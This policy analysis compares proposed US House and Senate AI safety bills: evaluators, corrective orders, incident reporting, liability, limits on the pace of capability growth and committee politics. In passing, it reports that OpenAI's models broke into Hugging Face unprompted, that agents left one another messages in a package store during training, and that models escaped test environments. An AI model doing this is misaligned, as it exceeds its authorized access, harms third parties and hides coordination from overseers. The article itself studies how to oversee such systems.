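| Published so far | Section-by-section summary | Outline and discussion draft |
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D) and Maloy (R) |
| Safety frameworks | July: required for large developers | Required |
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators, some of them assigned by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
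| Binding safety standards for models | No | Yes |
| Power to require a specific correction | Yes, through corrective orders | Unclear, though models must meet federal standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Required, including for near misses, deception and effects on critical infrastructure | Required |
| Civil penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force |
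| Liability for harm to outsiders | Probably left to Trahan's separate CLAIM Act draft | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions |
| Limits on the pace of development | None announced | The government could require them |
| Starting dates | Not announced | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Putting government evaluators inside AI companies would remove the problem of companies choosing and paying their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has inspectors based at every US nuclear power plant, and federal examiners have offices at the largest banks. They see daily operations that a visitor would miss, but they can grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside. For that reason, the commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

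Hiring is the bigger difficulty. Trahan's office would need enough experts to judge an outside evaluator's recommendations, while the SAFE AI Act would require the government to have enough staff to run the tests at every covered company each time a new model was ready. If it had too few staff, either the tests would become superficial or models would wait in a queue.

The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's AI advances. The center could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the resources it uses to develop frontier models, which could include computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems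 develop their successors without people directing the work.

This provision addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement. If AI systems can build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, a model could become dangerous between safety reviews. An evaluator who approved a company's safeguards in March might face a very different model by June.

A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to write, because there is no agreed way to measure them. A new model might do only slightly better than the last one on coding tests but far better at designing viruses. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would have the same weakness as the July bill's threshold, since developers could get around it with more efficient methods. Opponents could also argue that a limit on American companies would help Chinese ones catch up.

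Trahan's corrective orders could partly serve the same purpose. If an evaluator found that AI agents were changing a company's training software without human review, officials might order the company to add it. But they would first have to find that the company had not adequately reduced risk, and they probably could not set a general speed limit.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. Under current law, Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under a strict version of the new rule, it might have to prove only that OpenAI's models did the damage. The rule might not cover a break-in that a user requested, because the user intended it even though the developer didn't.

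### Which plan would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion

Jacobs defended the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". But tests before deployment might not have stopped the best-known case, at OpenAI, because the trouble began during training. If "internal deployment" begins only when employees start using a model for ordinary work, the required government tests might have come too late or not at all.

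Government evaluators already working at OpenAI might still have noticed agents leaving one another messages in the company's package store, if the evaluators could watch training as well as test finished models.

Trahan's rule on near misses seems better suited to this case because it could have required OpenAI to report what its staff noticed in late May. The SAFE AI Act also requires incident reports and might have the same effect if its definition of an incident includes such discoveries.

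Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. That is a long time in this field, but Trahan's plan could take longer. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would apply from 1 January 2029. On the July FRONTIER Act's timetable, the first IVO report might not arrive until the end of 2029. Trahan could shorten this timetable in the new text, and would have good reason to, because corrective orders may depend on those reports.

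The two plans could also end up in one bill. In September, Trahan and Beyer had jointly pressed House leaders to act on AI, and Beyer said on 19 November that the SAFE sponsors were still seeking advice and working with the committees responsible. A combined bill might use government evaluators for the riskiest tests and outside evaluators for the rest, and enforce both groups' findings with corrective orders.

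### The Senate's competing plans

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like Trahan, Schiff would rely on outside organizations for evaluations. The main difference is that when officials are slow or undecided, Schiff's plan keeps the model off the market, while Trahan's lets the company keep selling it until officials issue an order. Requiring approval first is therefore safer if the government is understaffed, but much more expensive for companies with harmless models.

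Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on 14 September that another group of senators was drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This was probably the bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, but a company may not learn whether its precautions were reasonable until a court decides, perhaps years after the harm. With a corrective order, officials tell the company what to change before any harm occurs.

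The September draft would also override state AI laws, so it directly conflicts with both House plans. If the Senate passed a bill like that and the House passed one like Trahan's, negotiators would have to allow stricter state laws, bar them, or bar them on only a few subjects and leave the rest to the states.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles on 7 October. She looks to the federal government to test AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). On that point she seems closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Trahan, who would leave most evaluation to independent organizations. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as committee chair when Democrats take over in January, so her preferences may soon matter more than the September draft.

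### Who would write the Senate's bill

Senators also disagree about which committee should be in charge. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who sent a letter about AI legislation on 19 November, has proposed a select committee. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has proposed a joint committee. Cruz has objected, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has raised questions.

A bill like Trahan's touches subjects handled by several Senate committees. Commerce handles technology and consumer products, Homeland Security handles cyberattacks on government systems, and Judiciary handles criminal penalties and many lawsuits. One committee would usually take the lead, but the others could demand changes or delay the bill.

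The Senate can create a select committee to handle one subject across those boundaries. Some select committees can only investigate and recommend, while others can also write bills and send them to the full Senate. The Senate's intelligence committee, set up in 1976 after revelations about spying on Americans, can write bills. A committee that could only recommend would leave Commerce and the others to write the law, and might add months to the process.

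A joint committee has members from both chambers. Today's joint committees mostly study subjects such as tax and the economy, and can't send bills to the floor. The main exception in modern times was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear technology from 1946 to 1977 and could write legislation. It gave Congress a group of members who understood a secretive and technical field. Critics came to think it was too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it.

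A joint committee with similar powers could help reconcile the House and Senate plans early. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and the chairs of existing committees rarely like giving up authority. Trahan could also lose influence if the work moved away from Energy and Commerce.

### Trump on guardrails and regulation

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). But on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026).

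In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November, the day the two House plans came out, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

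A president could describe Trahan's corrective orders as either guardrails or robust regulation, so these remarks don't settle whether Trump would sign her bill. His administration's actions are a better guide, and they have been tougher than his language. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, years before the July bill would have required an IVO. They also describe Schiff's licensing plan as in effect formalizing what the administration already does. Trump would find it hard to reject outside audits on principle now that his administration has demanded them.

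He might still prefer to have no law, because a statute would take away some of a president's freedom to tighten, relax or drop a demand like the one for auditors at any time. The July bill's section on emergency orders would have limited that freedom. But the public would be less protected without a law, because a future president could abandon the audits without asking Congress, and a company that refused an audit could challenge the government's authority to demand it.

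State laws may be the larger obstacle. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but both House plans would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal minimum. Both plans also call for a new regulator, and in March the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The White House has become more worried about AI security since then, so it may have softened its opposition to a new regulator.

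All of these plans would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Congress is investigating how Nvidia's AI chips may have reached China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take over. Those hearings could make Democrats less willing to give the secretary broad discretion over which models to block, and could take up committee time that might otherwise go to AI safety bills.

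### What can happen before 3 January

Very little time remains in the current Congress. H.R. 9925 is still in committee, and the revision would first need legislative text.

Even if leaders attached one of the plans to a larger bill, Trump could block it by doing nothing. A president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress is in session when the time runs out, the bill becomes law without a signature. If Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return, the bill dies and Congress has no veto to override. An unsigned bill that reached Trump after about 22 December would die this way, because the 10 days would end after this Congress does.

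Starting again in January would cost the sponsors little, and Trahan would no longer have to amend a bill that Obernolte sponsored.

### Votes in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a markup, and Obernolte will no longer chair the House research and technology subcommittee, so Trahan will need House Republicans less than she did in July. Her seat on Energy and Commerce also gives her an advantage over the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, none of whom sits on that committee.

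Passing a bill will be harder in the Senate, where Democrats will be short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate and will need several Republicans. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can accept both strict federal rules and stronger state laws, but Maloy is only one member of the House. Republicans who want to limit state laws would have a strong bargaining position, and they might offer to vote for corrective orders in exchange for a ceiling like the one in the July bill.

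Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress rarely does this, but on 1 January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill. That bill paid for the military and already had large majorities, which a stand-alone AI bill might not have. This is one reason the sponsors might try to put their provisions into a defense bill.

Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it. That might appeal to a president who dislikes regulation but doesn't want to be blamed for the next AI incident.

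Politicians in both parties called for AI safeguards in opinion articles for Transformer's series on the 2028 election. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Lawmakers can't tell from a general wish for a slowdown whether to choose corrective orders, licenses or government testers, but that wish may make voting against all of them riskier.

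Some Democrats might still prefer to wait for a president more likely to sign a strong bill. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that month with its 18-month delay intact, most of the new rules would not apply until July 2030.
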